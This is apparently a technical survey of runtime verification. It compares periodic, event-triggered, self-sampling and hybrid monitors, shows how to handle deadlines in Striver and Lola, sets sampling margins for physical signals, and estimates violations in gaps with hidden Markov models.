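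Storing more writes than necessary rarely did much harm. Running times hardly differed between the exact and approximate solutions, and memory use differed by at most about 0.1 megabytes, except for Blowfish, an encryption program, where it rose by up to 15 megabytes. For Blowfish, the genetic algorithm's solution stored far fewer writes than the greedy method's but used much more memory. This can happen because all these methods minimise the number of places in the code where the program stores a value, while memory use depends on how often the program passes through those places between two snapshots. A single place inside a loop that runs often can fill more memory than many places outside it.

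Navabpour and colleagues conclude that NP-completeness is no obstacle in practice. Their results support this for choosing what to store, but loops still limit how far any method can collapse a graph.

### Three monitors on a microcontroller board

Bonakdarpour and colleagues tested their approach on SNU, a benchmark suite of small real-time programs for tasks such as sorting, filtering signals and calculating square roots. They ran the programs on an MCB1700 microcontroller board under a real-time operating system. Each program ran its main function 500 times with new inputs. They monitored the two variables that each program's instructions used most.

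The experiment compared three monitor modes. The event-triggered monitor stopped the program at each watched write and read the new value. The plain periodic monitor used the longest sampling period that misses no state change, and read both variables at each stop. The periodic monitor with a history also read the stored values, and ran with periods 50 and 100 times as long.

The plain periodic monitor had predictable overhead, which was one of the aims. Its readings were evenly spaced and always covered the same variables, so each took about the same time. The event-triggered monitor's overhead varied widely in a sorting program, where one event could require reading a whole array and the next only a single number. In a search program that had only integer variables to watch, the two monitors were about equally steady. Keeping a history can remove the periodic monitor's advantage, because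 the number of stored values changes from one reading to the next. In the program jfdctint, that number varied by 25 with the 50-fold period, and the time per reading varied more than it did with the event-triggered monitor.

In exchange for this steadiness, the plain periodic monitor slowed the programs more than the event-triggered one did. This was partly because it read both variables every time and partly because many of its readings were redundant, meaning that no watched write had happened since the previous reading. In minver, a program that inverts matrices, it took 209,213 redundant readings, or 0.70 for every watched write. Since each write also needs a reading of its own, the periodic monitor took about 1.7 readings per write, compared with one for the event-triggered monitor. The program took 1.33 times as long to run as it did with event-triggered monitoring.

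With a history, the redundant readings disappeared in all the SNU programs. In the square-root program, sqrt, the monitor ran 93 percent fewer times. Sqrt, select and qurt all ran faster than they did with the event-triggered monitor. Most of the overhead in these programs came from stopping and restarting them, and a history lets the monitor handle many changes in one stop.

This required little memory. The program lms needed the most, 5,088 bits (636 bytes), for a sampling period 100 times as long. Its running time fell by 57 percent, presumably compared with the plain periodic monitor.

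But even with a history and the 50-fold period, lms and insertsort, another sorting program, ran longer than with the event-triggered monitor. In these two programs, reading values took more time than stopping and restarting. A history reduces the number of stops, but the program takes time to store each change and the monitor still has to read it. Whether a history saves time therefore depends on how long a stop takes compared with a read, which engineers can measure before choosing a mode.

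The experiment measured only the time taken to extract the data. None of the monitors evaluated a rule, so the experiment doesn't show how many violations each would catch, and only the theorem supports the claim that the periodic monitors miss none. The measurements probably also overstate the relative advantage of history. A complete monitor would have to move its automaton one step for every change, whether it received the changes one at a time or in a batch, and this would add about the same overhead to both modes.

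The article also contradicts itself about sqrt. It first reports that sqrt ran faster with a history than with the event-triggered monitor because the monitoring overhead was lower. It later plots sqrt's accumulated overhead, including both versions with a history, and concludes that event-triggered monitoring had less overhead than the time-triggered approaches. The two passages might use different measures, but the article doesn't explain the difference. The plot is also hard to interpret because its vertical axis goes up to 6 million seconds of overhead for a run of about 250 seconds. The sqrt result is therefore weak evidence that a history can beat event triggering, and the results for select and qurt are better evidence.

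The later part covers the worst case, which determines how much processor time real-time engineers must reserve. For every length of time that Bonakdarpour and colleagues examined, the busiest stretch of sqrt contained more runs of the event-triggered monitor than of the periodic ones, so they argue that the event-triggered monitor needs the larger reservation. This is plausible when the periodic monitor has a history, but less clear for the plain periodic monitor, which needs a separate reading for every write and so runs about as often as the event-triggered monitor even during a burst. They acknowledge that the required reservation also depends on how long each interruption takes.

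### Periods that follow the program

Using a single sampling period for the whole run can be wasteful, because the shortest time between any two writes in the code determines it. Even if those writes are in a function that the program rarely calls, the monitor samples that often throughout the run.

*Path-aware Time-triggered Runtime Verification* (2012) describes a monitor that adjusts its sampling period to the part of the code the program is executing. It uses symbolic execution, which analyzes code with symbols in place of concrete values, to predict where the program will go next. In tests on the SNU programs, this reduced the sampling frequency by a factor of up to 3.5, the overhead by up to 69 percent and the number of redundant readings by up to 86 percent.

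The method so far also covers only one sequential program. Navabpour's dissertation, *Time-triggered Runtime Verification of Real-time Embedded Systems*, extends it to multicore systems, where the optimisation chooses how often each monitor runs and which core each system component runs on. The dissertation also presents RiTHM, an open-source tool that automates periodic monitoring for embedded C programs.

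Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Scheerer (2025) point out in *Active Monitoring with RTLola* that a fixed frequency also treats all inputs equally. If one variable can change every microsecond and another only once a second, the monitor reads both every microsecond. In their approach, the monitor can query sensors one at a time and chooses which to read next.

### Programs that sample themselves

An external monitor that interrupts a program has drawbacks of its own. Each interruption makes the processor switch from the program to the monitor and back. If the program is waiting for input, the monitor keeps waking up although nothing can have changed. If the monitor crashes during a reading, the program may never resume. Some small operating systems, such as TinyOS, cannot run a separate monitor at all.

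*Time-triggered Program Self-monitoring* (Bonakdarpour, Thomas and Fischmeister, 2012) proposes building the readings into the program. Given a sampling period T, the method inserts instructions that read the watched variables and pass them to a monitoring function. It places these instructions so that on every path through the code, the next reading comes after at most T, which makes a timer unnecessary.

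One example is a loop that tests a variable x and then either adds 1 to it or subtracts 10. Each iteration takes two time units and writes x once, so the longest sampling period that misses no change is two time units. One reading per iteration, taken at the test, is enough, and an event-triggered monitor would take the same number because it reads x once per write. In code that runs for a long time without writing to a monitored variable, the self-sampling program keeps taking readings, while an event-triggered monitor takes none.

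Finding the smallest number of places is again NP-complete, and the proof again uses vertex cover. The exact method gives each block a yes-or-no variable for whether it contains a reading. A logical condition requires every path from a block with a reading to reach another reading within T. A solver then looks for the solution with the fewest readings. The greedy alternative starts at the beginning of the program, follows every path for a distance of T, puts a reading at the end of each, and repeats from the new readings.

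On six benchmark programs, the greedy method inserted nearly twice as many readings as the exact one. For adpcm, the largest program, the greedy method chose 70 of 158 blocks, while the exact method chose 29 but took almost four hours. Both methods must handle loops specially, because a loop that contains no reading could run longer than T.

With the exact placement, the self-sampling programs ran on average twice as fast as the same programs with an external periodic monitor. With the greedy placement, they ran 1.6 times as fast. They switched between processes about as rarely as the unmonitored programs, while the external monitor increased the number of switches by orders of magnitude. Even with the exact placement, however, the self-sampling programs took about twice as long as they did without monitoring.

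The comparison put the external monitor at a disadvantage because, for that version, the program also copied the watched variable to shared memory every time it changed, which added an event-triggered overhead to the periodic one. The sampling periods, between 25 and 1,000 nanoseconds, were based on each program's general structure and the requirement to take at least one sample. The results therefore show how fast the two methods are at equal periods, but those periods may not be short enough to catch every change.

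With self-sampling, T also no longer limits the delay in seconds. The method measures distances in the code with best-case times, so a reading can come later than T if the program runs more slowly. The monitor still misses no changes, provided that T is no longer than the longest sampling period, because the gaps between writes are measured with the same best-case times and a slow run does not change where the readings lie relative to the writes. Engineers who need a guaranteed detection time would have to measure the distances with worst-case times.

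The difference is greatest when the program stops. While the program waits for input, it takes no readings. In a sequential program, the watched variables cannot change during the wait, so the monitor misses no change, but it cannot notice that a deadline has passed.

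## Deadlines and continuously changing quantities

A deadline can pass without an event to wake an event-triggered monitor. Suppose a rule requires the system to revoke access within 60 seconds of a task's end. A late revocation still wakes the monitor, which can then compare the revocation time with the task's end time. The worst case the rule was meant to prevent is that access is never revoked. If that happens and no other event occurs, the monitor never wakes, and its verdict stays "inconclusive" for as long as the access stays open.

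Any later event, even an unrelated one, would let the event-triggered monitor compare the clock with the deadline and report the violation, but if that event comes at 15:00, the report is almost three hours late. A periodic monitor that has recorded the task's end reports the violation at most one sampling period after the deadline.

### Timers and heartbeats

The usual remedy is a timer. The monitor sets one for 60 seconds when the task ends and cancels it if the revocation arrives in time. Otherwise, the timer's expiry is an event that wakes the monitor, which then reports the violation.

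Gorostiaga and Sánchez's *Striver* presents a language for monitoring streams of timestamped events. Its timer is an operator called "delay". If a stream has an event at time t with value v, the operator produces an event at t + v, unless another event occurs in the stream in between. For the deadline rule, each task's end would put the value "60 seconds" into the stream, and each revocation would put in "infinity", which cancels the timer. A revocation after exactly 60 seconds is still in time but too late to cancel the timer, so the monitor has to check for one at that moment before it raises an alarm.

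Timers can be lost when overlapping tasks use the same stream. If task A ends at 12:00:05 and task B at 12:00:30, B's timer replaces A's, and the monitor does not wake at 12:01:05, when A's deadline passes. Gorostiaga and Sánchez therefore add a second operator that keeps all pending timers. The basic language requires storing only the last two events of each stream, however long the trace becomes. With the new operator, memory use has no fixed limit, because the number of timers depends on how many tasks end within a minute.

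A heartbeat is a message that arrives at regular intervals whether or not anything has happened. Two lines of Striver define a clock that produces an event every second, and the event-triggered monitor can check all open deadlines at each event, which makes it partly periodic. Its verdicts may then be up to a second late, but one clock serves every task.

Heartbeats from the monitored system also help with lost and delayed messages. When a timer runs out, the system may have revoked access on time while the message about it is still on its way. If messages arrive in order, a heartbeat confirming "no further events up to 12:01:05" rules this out. Before Striver's algorithm can evaluate a moment, it likewise needs either the next event of each input stream or confirmation that there was none up to that moment. If the heartbeats stop, the monitor can report lost contact rather than a missed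 deadline. Without heartbeats, it can wait a few extra seconds before raising the alarm, but a message that takes longer still causes a false alarm.

### Judging a rule at events or at every instant

Running the monitor only at events delays or prevents a verdict on the revocation rule, and it produces the wrong verdict on some other rules. Suppose a password must never be more than 24 hours old, and the only events are password changes. Somebody changes the password on Monday at 9:00 and again on Wednesday at 9:00. The password is new right after each change, so a monitor that evaluates the rule only on the state after each event finds no violation. But the password was too old from Tuesday at 9:00 until Wednesday at 9:00.

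The two judgements differ because "always" can mean "at every event" or "at every instant", and metric temporal logic allows both readings. A timer that expires on Tuesday at 9:00 lets the monitor check the rule at the instant it would otherwise miss. Rewriting the rule to limit the time between changes would also expose the violation, but not until the password is changed on Wednesday, and never if nobody changes it again.

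Rules that count events within a time window raise a similar problem. Suppose the limit is five deployments in any minute, and there are three at 12:00:50 and three more at 12:01:05. A monitor that restarts its count at the beginning of each minute counts three in each and misses the violation, although six deployments happened within 15 seconds. Gorostiaga and Sánchez keep an exact count by adding one when an event arrives and subtracting one when it leaves the window. This takes a constant number of operations per event, but the monitor has to store every event still in the window. An upper limit only needs to be checked when an event arrives. A lower limit, such as at least one backup in any 24 hours, can be broken when an old event leaves the window, so the monitor needs a timer or a clock to trigger a check then.

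### When a synchronous monitor can replace a timed one

Lola, an older language for stream monitoring, has no built-in clock. Its streams are synchronous, meaning that every input has a value at every position and each position represents the same moment in all of them. Lola therefore suits data that a system collects at regular intervals, while Striver suits events that arrive at unpredictable times. In *Unifying the Time-Event Spectrum for Stream Runtime Verification*, Gorostiaga, Danielsson and Sánchez prove when a monitor in one language can replace a monitor in the other.

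Every well-formed Lola specification, roughly one in which no value depends on itself, can be translated into Striver. The translation uses the position numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on as timestamps, and replaces "the previous position" with "the previous event".

Going from Striver to Lola requires a list of times that includes every moment at which any input or output stream has an event. The proof calls this list a temporal backbone. Each time on it becomes one position in Lola, with a "no event" symbol wherever a stream has nothing at that time. The output moments have to be on the list too, and this is where deadlines cause trouble. Gorostiaga and colleagues describe three ways to build it:

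- The full-time backbone contains every tick of the smallest time unit. It works for every rule, but most positions are empty if events are rare.
- The event-driven backbone contains only the times of input events. It is efficient but works only for rules without timers.
- The isochronous backbone adds moments that don't depend on the input, such as the end of every hour. It is also efficient, but a timer that starts when a task ends doesn't fit, because its expiry depends on when the task ended.

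An exact monitor for the revocation deadline needs the full-time backbone in Lola. An isochronous backbone with a check every second supports only a slightly different rule, whose verdict can come up to a second late.

Gorostiaga and colleagues measured the overhead on sensor recordings of one person in an apartment, made on the working days of four weeks. One rule limits television to three hours a day. If the television goes on at 18:00 and off at 22:30, the violation happens at 21:00, when there is usually no event. To report it at that moment, the Lola monitor had to process one position for every second of the recording.

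It processed about 6,100 to 6,400 positions a second, roughly as fast as Striver processed events, but there were far more positions than events. The longest recording covers about 25 days, or more than two million seconds, and processing it at that rate takes almost six minutes. A constant rate implies that processing time grows in proportion to the recording's length, although the article describes the growth as exponential. The two languages performed similarly on rules that needed no input-dependent timer. On the longest recording, an event-driven rule ran at about 12,200 events a second in Striver and 10,500 in Lola. These rates are only roughly comparable, because Striver counts two readings with the same timestamp as two events and Lola counts them as one.

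A further test used an artificial energy model to examine when a monitor on a small device should sleep. Sleeping right after each event saved energy if the next event was far off, but used more energy than staying awake if the next event came soon, because waking up also takes energy.

### Deadlines in periodic snapshots

A monitor that has only snapshots can still judge many deadlines, with some uncertainty. Suppose it reads two lasting flags, *ended* and *revoked*, every 10 seconds. The task ended at some point in the 10 seconds before the first snapshot that shows *ended*, and the same holds for the revocation. If the two first snapshots are m sampling periods apart, the real gap is more than (m − 1)·10 and less than (m + 1)·10 seconds. For the 60-second rule, this gives:

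| Periods between the two snapshots | Real gap | Verdict on this deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | Under 60 s | Met |
| 6 | Between 50 and 70 s | Unknown |
| 7 or more | Over 60 s | Missed |

The monitor can report a violation without waiting for the revocation. If the sixth snapshot after the one that first showed *ended* still shows no revocation, more than 60 seconds have passed.

Furia and Rossi (2009) prove a general version of this result in *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*. If "eventually, between 2 and 5 seconds from now" holds throughout a series of snapshots taken every second, then "eventually, between 1 and 6 seconds from now" holds at every instant in continuous time. The interval grows by one sampling period on each side for "eventually" and shrinks by the same amount for "always". Conversely, a rule that holds at every instant in continuous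 time also holds in the snapshots with its original interval, apart from rounding to whole periods, so a violation in the snapshots is a real violation.

Their result covers formulas that do not put one temporal operator inside another. Deadline rules can still qualify, because each formula is required to hold at every instant, which makes the rule's outer "always" implicit. They also assume that every state lasts at least one sampling period, much as the longest sampling period for a program is chosen so that watched writes are far enough apart. An event that is true only for a single instant breaks this assumption however short the sampling period T is, so the example uses flags that stay true for some time.

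### Temperatures and other physical quantities

A temperature can violate a safety property without producing any event that a program could report. It can also exceed a limit for only a tenth of a second, so no sampling period is guaranteed to be shorter than the violation. But many physical quantities have a maximum rate of change, and a monitor can rely on that rate rather than on sampling faster than the shortest violation.

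Suppose a tank must never exceed 100 °C, its contents heat up by at most 2 °C a second, and the monitor takes a sample every 3 seconds. The temperature can rise by at most 6 °C between samples, so if a sample reads 94 °C or less, the tank can't exceed 100 °C before the next one. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a sample reads above 94 °C will therefore always do so before a breach. If the tank heats at the maximum rate, the alarm may come only a moment before the breach, but slower heating leaves more time.

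Raising an alarm above 94 °C can cause false alarms. If the temperature rises to 96 °C and stays there, the monitor raises an alarm at every sample although nothing has broken the rule. It may help to give the two kinds of alarm different names, because a reading above 100 °C proves a violation, while one between 94 and 100 °C means only that a violation is possible before the next sample.

In general, with a limit L and a maximum rate of increase r, the monitor has to raise the alarm above

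L − r·T

where T is the longest time that can pass between samples, including any delays in the schedule. If the sensor can be wrong by e degrees and the heater keeps heating for a seconds after the alarm, the threshold falls to L − r·(T + a) − e. With an error of 1 °C and a shutdown time of 2 seconds, the tank's threshold is 100 − 2·5 − 1 = 89 °C.

More frequent samples allow a smaller margin. Without sensor error or shutdown time, the figures for the tank are:

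| Sampling period | Samples per minute | Alarm above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 6 | 80 °C |
| 3 s | 20 | 94 °C |
| 1 s | 60 | 98 °C |
| 0.1 s | 600 | 99.8 °C |

Engineers can also work out the sampling period from the normal operating temperature. If the tank usually reaches 96 °C, the margin can be at most 4 °C, so the sampling period can be at most 2 seconds.

A monitor that only has to detect past breaches can use a smaller margin, because it has the samples on both sides of each gap. Assume that the tank also cools by at most 2 °C a second, and that two consecutive samples both read 95 °C. The temperature could have risen for at most 1.5 seconds before it had to start falling to return to 95 °C in time for the second sample, so it never exceeded 98 °C. For samples x₁ and x₂, the highest possible temperature between them is (x₁ + x₂ + r·T)/2. The monitor can therefore rule out a breach once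 it has the second sample, but a monitor that has to warn in advance must raise the alarm at the first.

### The margin for more complicated rules

*Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2007) extends the margin to rules with several conditions and time intervals. MITL is a version of metric temporal logic in which a rule cannot name an exact instant, such as "exactly 5 seconds later". In the paper, as in signal temporal logic, atomic propositions are statements about the value of a signal, such as "the temperature is at most 100".

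Their method replaces true and false with a number, the robustness estimate, which measures how far the samples are from changing the verdict. For "at most 100 °C", a sample of 93 °C has a robustness of 7. "And" and "always" take the smallest of the numbers they combine, because a single false value makes them false. "Or" and "eventually" take the largest. Samples of 90, 93 and 91 °C therefore give "always at most 100 °C" a robustness of 7.

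The next step is to find a function E such that the signal changes by at most E(Δ) within any time Δ. For the tank, E(Δ) = 2Δ, assuming the rate limit applies to both heating and cooling. If the robustness is larger than E of the longest gap between samples, the signal cannot cross the remaining distance before the next sample, so the rule also holds between samples. Here the robustness is 7 and E of the longest gap is 6, so the tank stayed within its temperature limit.

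The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Samples of 90, 95 and 91 °C have a robustness of 5, so this test gives no guarantee, even though the formula for two neighbouring samples shows that the temperature stayed below 97 °C between them.

Fainekos and Pappas also place conditions on the sampling times, so that the time intervals in a rule contain enough samples. Suppose a pressure must stay low between 1 and 2 seconds after ignition, but the monitor samples only at 0 and 3 seconds. No sample falls in the interval, so the "always" condition is true by default, whatever the pressure did.

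*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) shows why reducing a signal to true and false values loses too much information. Two signals can both satisfy the rule that a value below −10 must be followed by one above 10 within 2 time units. One satisfies it by a wide margin, but the other barely exceeds 10, so a little noise can make it break the rule. A monitor that converts every sample to true or false before evaluating the rule cannot distinguish the two signals.

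Furia and Rossi's condition limits how soon a state can change again, which suits flags and switches but fails for a temperature that hovers around 100 °C. Fainekos and Pappas's condition limits how fast the value can change, so it still works when the temperature crosses the limit briefly, but it requires a trustworthy value for r. This value is best derived from physics, such as the maximum power of the heater. If only past samples are available, Fainekos and Pappas suggest estimating the rate from them. This weakens the guarantee, because a fire or a broken valve may heat the tank faster than anything in the record. There is no guarantee for a quantity with no known limit on its rate of change, such as a score for how far an AI agent has drifted from its task.

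Striver does not solve this problem either. Gorostiaga and Sánchez translate signal temporal logic into it only for signals that stay constant between events. A monitor that treats the last temperature reading as valid until the next one arrives needs the same margin as any other sampling monitor.

### Sampling when the value has moved

A system can take a sample whenever the value has moved by a set amount, instead of at fixed times. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compares the two methods at the same average number of samples. The control problem is to keep a value close to zero while random disturbances push it away. In the simplest case, the system is an integrator, so the value is the sum of all past disturbances and corrections. Without corrections, it follows a continuous random walk.

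The periodic controller measures the value every h seconds and applies the best constant correction until the next measurement. The threshold-based controller waits until the value reaches d or −d and then resets it to zero with a sudden impulse. In suitable units, the random walk takes d² seconds on average to reach a threshold, so setting d² = h gives both controllers the same average rate. The variance, which here is the average squared distance from zero, comes out as follows:

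| Sampling | Correction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic | Constant until the next sample | 0.79h |
| Periodic | Impulse | 0.50h |
| Threshold-based | Impulse | 0.17h |

The variance of the conventional periodic controller is 4.7 times that of the threshold-based one, so it would have to sample 4.7 times as often to do equally well. Part of the threshold-based controller's advantage comes from its use of impulses. If both controllers use them, the ratio falls to 3, which is due to the sampling method. The advantage is larger for unstable systems (those that move away from zero by themselves), especially when samples are far apart.

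The calculation assumes exact measurements, immediate corrections and a system whose state is a single number. In a later version, *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (2002), Åström and Bernhardsson claim better performance only for "some simple systems". The comparison also concerns control, not the detection of violations, so the factor of 3 does not apply to coverage. For monitoring, a sensor with a threshold at d still guarantees that the value stayed within d of zero while the sensor was silent. Periodic samples of a random walk give no such guarantee, because a random walk has no maximum speed r, which the margin method requires.

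The calculation also allows events to be arbitrarily close together. In *Event-Based Control over Networks*, Henningsson and Cervin (2006) point out that no network could reserve enough capacity for this in the worst case. They therefore require a minimum time between events and compare the result with a periodic controller that uses this minimum as its period. The threshold-based controller has about 20 percent less variance, and its events are on average about 60 percent further apart. If the threshold is set to give the same variance as the periodic controller, controlling the integrator takes 64 percent fewer events. The variance falls by much less than a factor of 3, but the minimum time limits the worst burst of events. If the disturbances are much stronger than expected, the controller triggers at almost every opportunity and behaves like the periodic one.

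The system still needs a way to detect when the value reaches the threshold. Some sensors do this in hardware. An encoder on a motor sends a pulse whenever the shaft has turned by a certain angle, and a comparator, a small analog circuit, switches its output when a voltage passes a reference value. Without such hardware, a digital system has to sample the value quickly and ignore most of the samples, which Åström and Bernhardsson describe as the common method today. They find that this causes almost no loss of performance if the time between samples is much shorter than the average time between threshold crossings.

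Threshold-based sampling in software therefore saves messages, evaluations and corrections, but not measurements. This can still be worthwhile if a simple check on the sensor takes far less energy than waking the full monitor. The fast check also needs a margin, but a very small one. For the tank, a check every 10 milliseconds needs a margin of 0.02 °C.

A sensor that reports only when a value crosses a limit sends nothing while the value stays within its limits, but it also sends nothing if it has failed. A regular heartbeat message lets the monitor tell these two cases apart. Henningsson and Cervin warn of a related problem in control, where an unexpected delay between sensor and actuator can leave the system in a state that produces no more events.

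## Combining triggers within an overhead budget

A threshold sensor that also sends a heartbeat combines an event trigger with a schedule. Program monitors can do the same, usually to save processor time. Event triggering has less overhead when the watched variables rarely change, and periodic monitoring with a history can have less during a burst of changes.

### Switching modes by program region

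*Reducing Monitoring Overhead by Integrating Event- and Time-triggered Techniques* (Wu, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) proposes a hybrid monitor that switches between event and periodic modes as the program runs. Wu's thesis explains the method in detail. Before the program runs, an analysis assigns one mode to each basic block. In event mode, every write to a watched variable calls the monitor. In periodic mode, the program stores each new value in a history, and a timer wakes the monitor.

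The assignment depends on the overhead of handling one event, storing one change, taking one sample, and switching in each direction. It also depends on how often the program goes from each block to the next, which engineers can estimate by profiling earlier runs.

Suppose a program spends 10,000 clock cycles on initialisation, with two watched writes, and then runs a loop that makes 100 watched writes in 1,000 cycles. One of Wu's test settings puts the cost of storing a change at 50 cycles and each of the other costs at 100. With a sampling period of 500 cycles, the overhead in cycles is:

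| Mode | Initialisation | Switch | Loop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event-triggered | 200 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,200 |
| Periodic with a history | 2,120 | 0 | 6,200 | 8,320 |
| Hybrid | 200 | 100 | 6,200 | 6,500 |

In periodic mode, storing 100 values lengthens the loop from 1,000 to 6,000 cycles, so the monitor takes 12 samples during the loop. It takes about 20 more during initialisation, nearly all of them useless. The hybrid monitor avoids the initialisation samples and still misses no change, because every write to a watched variable reaches either the monitor or the history. Before returning to event mode, it has to process the remaining history, or it would receive the changes in the wrong order.

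Finding the best assignment is hard because the number of samples in a block depends on when the last sample was taken, which in turn depends on the path the program took to the block. Calculating the overhead of a proposed assignment may require going through every path, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the program. Wu therefore thinks the problem is probably outside NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Choosing which changes to store is in NP, so finding the best assignment is probably harder. If a loop can run any number of times, no method can find the best assignment.

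Wu's heuristic cuts the control-flow graph wherever paths branch or join. It estimates the number of samples in each straight stretch separately, dividing the time spent in periodic mode by the sampling period. It then uses an integer linear program to look for the assignment with the lowest estimated total.

Wu tested the heuristic on six SNU programs of 20 to 250 lines, using a simulator of the MCB1700 board. The periods were 10 and 20 times the longest sampling period that misses no change without a history. The results fell into three groups:

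- In crc, which has a long initialisation without watched writes and two tight loops with one each, the hybrid monitor had clearly less overhead than either single mode at every cost setting.
- In bs, fibcall, insertsort and matmult, the watched writes were dense and evenly spread. The heuristic chose periodic mode throughout, and this was the cheapest mode.
- In fir, the heuristic correctly chose event mode for the shorter period. For the longer one it chose a hybrid that had slightly more overhead than event mode alone.

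Switching therefore clearly helped in only one of the six programs. In the others, the heuristic was useful because it usually picked the better single mode. The insertsort result also differs from the earlier measurements on a real board, where the program ran faster with event triggering than with a history. The overhead model may explain this, since it assigns the same overhead to every sample, however many stored values the monitor has to read.

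Horstmann, Hoffmann and Fröhlich, in *Performance Monitoring Features in EPOS*, point out that control-flow graphs are hard to generate for complex multicore real-time systems. One of their monitors combines the triggers without such a graph. It is part of a small operating system and takes a sample when the system performs a scheduling operation, provided at least one sampling period has passed since the last sample. This avoids separate timer interrupts, but a sample comes late if no scheduling operation occurs when it is due.

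At 100 samples a second, this monitor reduced the processor's idle time by 0.29 percent on average, compared with 0.12 percent for a monitor with its own timer. A third version, which stored a sample at the end of each job, seemed to increase idle time by 0.15 percent. Horstmann and colleagues partly attribute such results to tasks that compete for shared memory. All three triggers had low overhead, but the differences are too small to show which had the lowest. The monitors only recorded performance data and did not evaluate any rule.

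### Turning monitoring off to stay within a budget

A hybrid monitor minimises the expected overhead but does not limit it. In *Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead*, Huang, Seyster and colleagues let the user choose a target overhead. A controller turns event-triggered monitoring off when the overhead is too high and on again as soon as the budget allows.

The simpler of their two designs has one controller for the whole program. A compiler plug-in makes an instrumented copy and a plain copy of each function. At every function call, the controller divides the total time spent on monitoring so far by the program's own running time. If the ratio is above the target, the program runs the plain copy. For example, if the target is 10 percent and monitoring has taken 0.12 seconds when the program's own running time is 1 second, the program runs plain copies until its own running time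 reaches 1.2 seconds.

Because the controller uses totals since the start, unused budget accumulates, and the target limits the average overhead but not the overhead during a burst. For example, after a quiet hour with a 10 percent target, the monitor has 360 seconds of unused budget. If a burst then causes 40 percent overhead, the controller first turns monitoring off after another 20 minutes of the program's running time.

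A busy function can also use up the budget, so that monitoring is off when a rare event occurs elsewhere. Huang and colleagues therefore designed a second version with a separate controller for each monitored function or memory area. If monitoring has been on for a time τ when an event occurs, and processing the event takes a time p, this controller turns monitoring off for

p/m − τ − p

where m is the share of total time that this function or memory area may use. With m = 10 percent, p = 10 microseconds and τ = 30 microseconds, the pause is 60 microseconds. The full cycle takes 100 microseconds, and monitoring takes up 10 of them. If the event had come after 90 microseconds or more, there would have been no pause. Rare events therefore get continuous monitoring, and only frequent ones have gaps. A main controller starts with equal shares and regularly raises all of them if the quiet functions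 leave part of the budget unused.

The control itself takes time, so the overhead was 1 to 4 percent even with a target of zero. In an early version it was 23 percent with all monitoring turned off, because the program read the processor's cycle counter at every function call, which took about 45 cycles each time. Huang and colleagues then had a separate thread regularly copy the counter to memory, where the program can read it much faster. The project's web page, Stony Brook University's *Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead*, shows a test with the compression program bzip2 in which the measured overhead closely follows the target.

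With an overhead target of 10 percent, the monitor typically determined the smallest and largest values of integer variables with an accuracy of 90 percent or better. Gaps in monitoring matter little for this task, since successive values of a loop counter are close together and missing one hardly changes the range. But a violation of a rule such as "no deployment before approval" can depend on a single event, so the 90 percent accuracy is a poor guide to how many violations of that rule the monitor would catch.

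The other application detects memory that a program has reserved but not used for a long time. The monitor blocks access to a memory area, so the next access triggers a hardware interrupt. The monitor then records the access, lifts the block for a while and lets the program continue. Because disuse triggers no interrupt, a background thread regularly checks for areas that have stayed blocked for longer than a set limit.

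When checking for unused memory, turning monitoring off function by function would cause false alarms, because memory would look unused whenever the function using it ran without instrumentation. Huang and colleagues instead control monitoring separately for each memory area and count only time when the area is blocked, since no access can go unnoticed then. The monitor can still miss a period of disuse only slightly longer than the limit, because it doesn't count the time before the block is restored.

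### Estimating what happened in the gaps

*Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) discusses two ways to deal with gaps in the observed events. One is to monitor part of the system completely. QVM, a monitor for Java programs, selects some objects, observes every event on them and ignores the rest. Its verdicts on the selected objects are exact, and if violations are spread evenly across objects, its coverage equals the share of objects it selects.

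Stoller and colleagues propose a method that allows gaps anywhere in the trace and still calculates how likely it is that the rule holds. It uses a hidden Markov model, which describes a system that moves between a few states with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only events, not the states, and each state produces each kind of event with a fixed probability. A learning algorithm estimates all these probabilities from complete traces of earlier runs.

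Suppose a server has two hidden states, normal operation and maintenance. Before each event, it moves from normal operation to maintenance with probability 0.1, and from maintenance back to normal operation with probability 0.5. The events have these probabilities:

| State | Secret file becomes public | Restart | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Maintenance | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

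The server is known to be in normal operation when monitoring goes off. The monitor misses two events and then sees a restart. The algorithm keeps one probability for each combination of hidden state and verdict:

| Hidden state and verdict | After one missed event | After two | After the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, not violated | 90.0% | 85.0% | 39.1% |
| Maintenance, not violated | 8.0% | 10.4% | 52.4% |
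| Normal, violated | 0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Maintenance, violated | 2.0% | 3.6% | 7.3% |
| Total probability of a violation | 2.0% | 4.6% | 8.6% |

The 3.6 percent in the fourth row, for example, is the sum of two probabilities. With probability 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.08 · 0.5 = 0.13, the server is in maintenance at the second missed event and has not yet violated the rule. It then makes the file public with probability 0.2, which gives 2.6 percent. The other 1 percent is the chance that the violation happened at the first missed event and the server stayed in maintenance.

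For the last column, the algorithm advances the state probabilities by one more step, multiplies each by the chance of a restart in that state, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The restart is not a violation, but it nearly doubles the probability of one because it suggests that the server was in maintenance.

If the number of missed events is unknown, the algorithm averages over the possible numbers. If one and two missed events were equally likely, the probability of a violation before the restart would be 3.3 percent. The lossy-stream monitors of Kushwaha and colleagues would raise no alarm in this example, because a violation is possible but not certain.

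Stoller and colleagues tested the method on simulated traces of a Mars rover, checking the rule that every command must eventually succeed without failing first. The simulator produced 200 traces averaging 587 events each, and about half of the traces broke the rule. They trained a model with six hidden states on half of the traces and tested it on the other half. Simulated overhead control removed 47 percent of the events.

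To measure accuracy, Stoller and colleagues grouped the test traces by estimated probability and compared each group's average estimate with the share of its traces that satisfied the rule. The average difference was 0.02, compared with 0.31 when they ignored the gaps and evaluated the rule on the remaining events.

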